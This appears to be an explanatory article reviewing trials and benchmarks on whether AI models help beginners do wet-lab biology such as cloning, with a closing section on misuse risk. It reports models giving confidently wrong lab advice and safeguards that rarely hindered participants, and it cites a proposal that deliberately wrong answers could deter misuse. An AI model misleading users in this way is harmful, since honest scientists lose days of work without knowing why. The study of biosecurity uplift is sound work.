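The AI group fell behind the internet group only at the last step of cloning. Participants received the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and two target plasmids, and had to work out which fragments would join to make each plasmid. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, although this task needs no manual skill and so is where one might expect a language model to help most. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

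The original analysis understated how often participants' plans were wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes a reanalysis from November 2026 by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis had counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had ordered several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method of joining them. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

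The success rate for the manual part of the task was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, and the AI group's overall rate would have been 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who found the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of the others may have misread sound advice. The internet group, which had no AI advice, succeeded 18% of the time, so the models' mistakes seem to have kept the AI group from a possible lead rather than put it far behind.

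### What sequencing shows, and when

A wrong fragment can be a subtle flaw because the later steps may look normal. If the fragment happens to fit, bacteria can take up the faulty plasmid and grow into healthy colonies. The DNA purified from them can also pass the usual tests of amount and purity, which measure how much light the sample absorbs. That absorption depends very little on the order of the DNA's letters. A control would show that the bacteria and reagents worked, but not that the fragment was correct.

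Sequencing reads the letters in order, and software then lines them up with the target and marks every difference. Suppose the target has 6,000 letters and someone has used the wrong 900-letter fragment in place of another of the same length. Two unrelated stretches of DNA agree at about a quarter of their positions by chance, so about 675 letters would differ:

1 − 675/6,000 ≈ 89% identical.

A single copying error in an otherwise correct plasmid would leave it 99.98% identical to the intended sequence. An isolated difference like this suggests a chance mutation, while a solid block of differences suggests that the wrong fragment was used.

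Full success required both plasmids to match their targets completely, apart from a list of permitted differences. Some of these differences have no effect on the encoded protein. Others come from the sequencing method, which tends to miss letters in long runs of the same letter. Without these exceptions, the check would have rejected some correct plasmids.

Sequencing reveals a wrong fragment only after the participant has used up the DNA and reagents, normally grown bacteria overnight twice, purified the plasmid and waited up to a day for the result. This takes three or four days, whereas a simulator such as the one in BenchBench-Cloning could have found the error before anyone ordered materials. A beginner also can't learn from the sequencing result what to do next, and asking the same model again may produce the same wrong fragment.

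The check worked in the trial because the researchers supplied the correct target sequences. In ordinary use, a model might suggest both the fragments and the target. If the model gets the plasmid's purpose wrong, the finished DNA could match the target and still be useless, just as an agent's code can pass tests when both are based on the same misreading of the specification.

### Better answers on paper

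*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit to beginners than the trial did, although many of the AI models were the same. In the study, 57 people worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. On a test of virology troubleshooting, beginners with AI scored 27.7%. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had less time per question and could use the internet but not AI.

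A written question usually contains everything the model needs, but a beginner at the bench has to know which details to mention, and the cause of a cloudy flask or an empty plate isn't obvious. An experiment also depends on many decisions. If a protocol has ten critical points and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in only about 35% of protocols (0.9¹⁰).

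Even on written questions, beginners with AI did worse than the models alone, scoring 25.3% on a molecular biology set where the models scored 49.2%. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers, but those who deferred to it more tended to do better, presumably because some participants had rejected correct answers. A person who can't tell right from wrong may reject a sound answer as well as accept a bad one, such as the wrong fragment. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

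### Beginners, prompts, hands and time

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. The wrong fragments fit this explanation well, and so does a change in the participants' opinions. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Those who used the models may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to tell what.

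Weak prompting probably contributed. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and some people hardly used the models. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and results. But the estimate is imprecise, and heavier users did not necessarily write better prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much less well than those from 2026, so both the user's prompt and the model may contribute to a wrong answer.

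Manual skill also mattered. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But manual skill can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires manual skill, yet it had by far the highest success rate of the core tasks.

More time might have helped the AI group, which was ahead at the intermediate steps, finish more of the work. It would have helped less if someone kept using the wrong fragment without suspecting it.

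The best-supported explanation for much of the failure in cloning is bad advice that beginners didn't notice. In the other tasks, poor manual skill and lack of time could explain more of the failure. A third group with a correct written protocol and no AI would have made the causes clearer. If most of that group had succeeded, the main obstacle would have been finding good instructions.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

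A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable but much weaker result. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to put a ready-made plasmid into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, from which cells make insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with o1 completed all three days of work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

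With five people per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which would hide some of the effect of bad instructions.

One person in each group passed the checks on all three days, but the final measurement found no proinsulin for either of them. The daily checks relied mainly on whether the bacteria grew, and bacteria can grow well without making the intended product. The study doesn't establish whether the instructions or the participants' technique caused these two failures. Without the final measurement, both people would have believed that the experiment had worked.

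While designing the study, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused the volunteers, but they could see that the button was missing, whereas a beginner can't tell by looking at a tube of DNA that it holds the wrong fragment. The o1 model did not seem to make the red-button mistake, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

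### Models from 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes from the trial, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That seems likely, at least for choosing fragments, but the evidence comes from the models' advice, not from beginners who followed it at the bench. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed were more cautious. After learning the trial's result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026. Their earlier predictions had been much too high, so they may have overcorrected.

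Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do after an experiment. In *LabBench*, a separate test from the LABBench2 described earlier, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria were based on the laboratory's actual decisions, so an equally good alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might give such a hint in passing, but a beginner with a failed plasmid probably couldn't.

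Ordinary laboratory evidence is also messier than the images in scientific papers, because everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, therefore introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

### Errors as an accidental barrier to misuse

Unreliable instructions also hinder people who want to use biology to cause harm. The trial's tasks were safe stand-ins for some of the skills involved, and AI did not clearly help people complete the core tasks, even though the models had no filters to stop them answering. If wrong fragments stopped nearly half of the people who requested materials, similar errors could also stop someone with harmful aims, who would find it risky to ask an expert for help. After seeing the result, 26 forecasters lowered their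 estimate of the chance of a very large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, while 30 left theirs unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Errors are therefore one plausible reason why the risk from the models of 2025 was lower than their test scores suggested, but they are not a dependable safeguard. Nobody designed them as one, and developers are working to remove them because they also waste honest scientists' time. Several of the mistakes have already disappeared. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

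The barrier is also weakest against the people who could do the most damage. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong fragment or find it by sequencing, and then correct the plan. The trial included no such people, and one of its authors argues in a personal post on METR's website that researchers should start designing trials that include experts now. A determined beginner could also keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

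Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals. The trial shows how wrong answers can also harm honest users, because participants who followed bad advice lost days of work without knowing why.

The existing safeguards also did not appear to hinder participants much. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some of these participants may have met a refusal without mentioning it, and many questions may not have triggered one, so the figure is not the rate at which the safeguards failed.

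Trials are too slow to show when the accidental protection has gone. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The post on METR's website recommends running such trials about twice a year, and advises companies to have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows they are needed.
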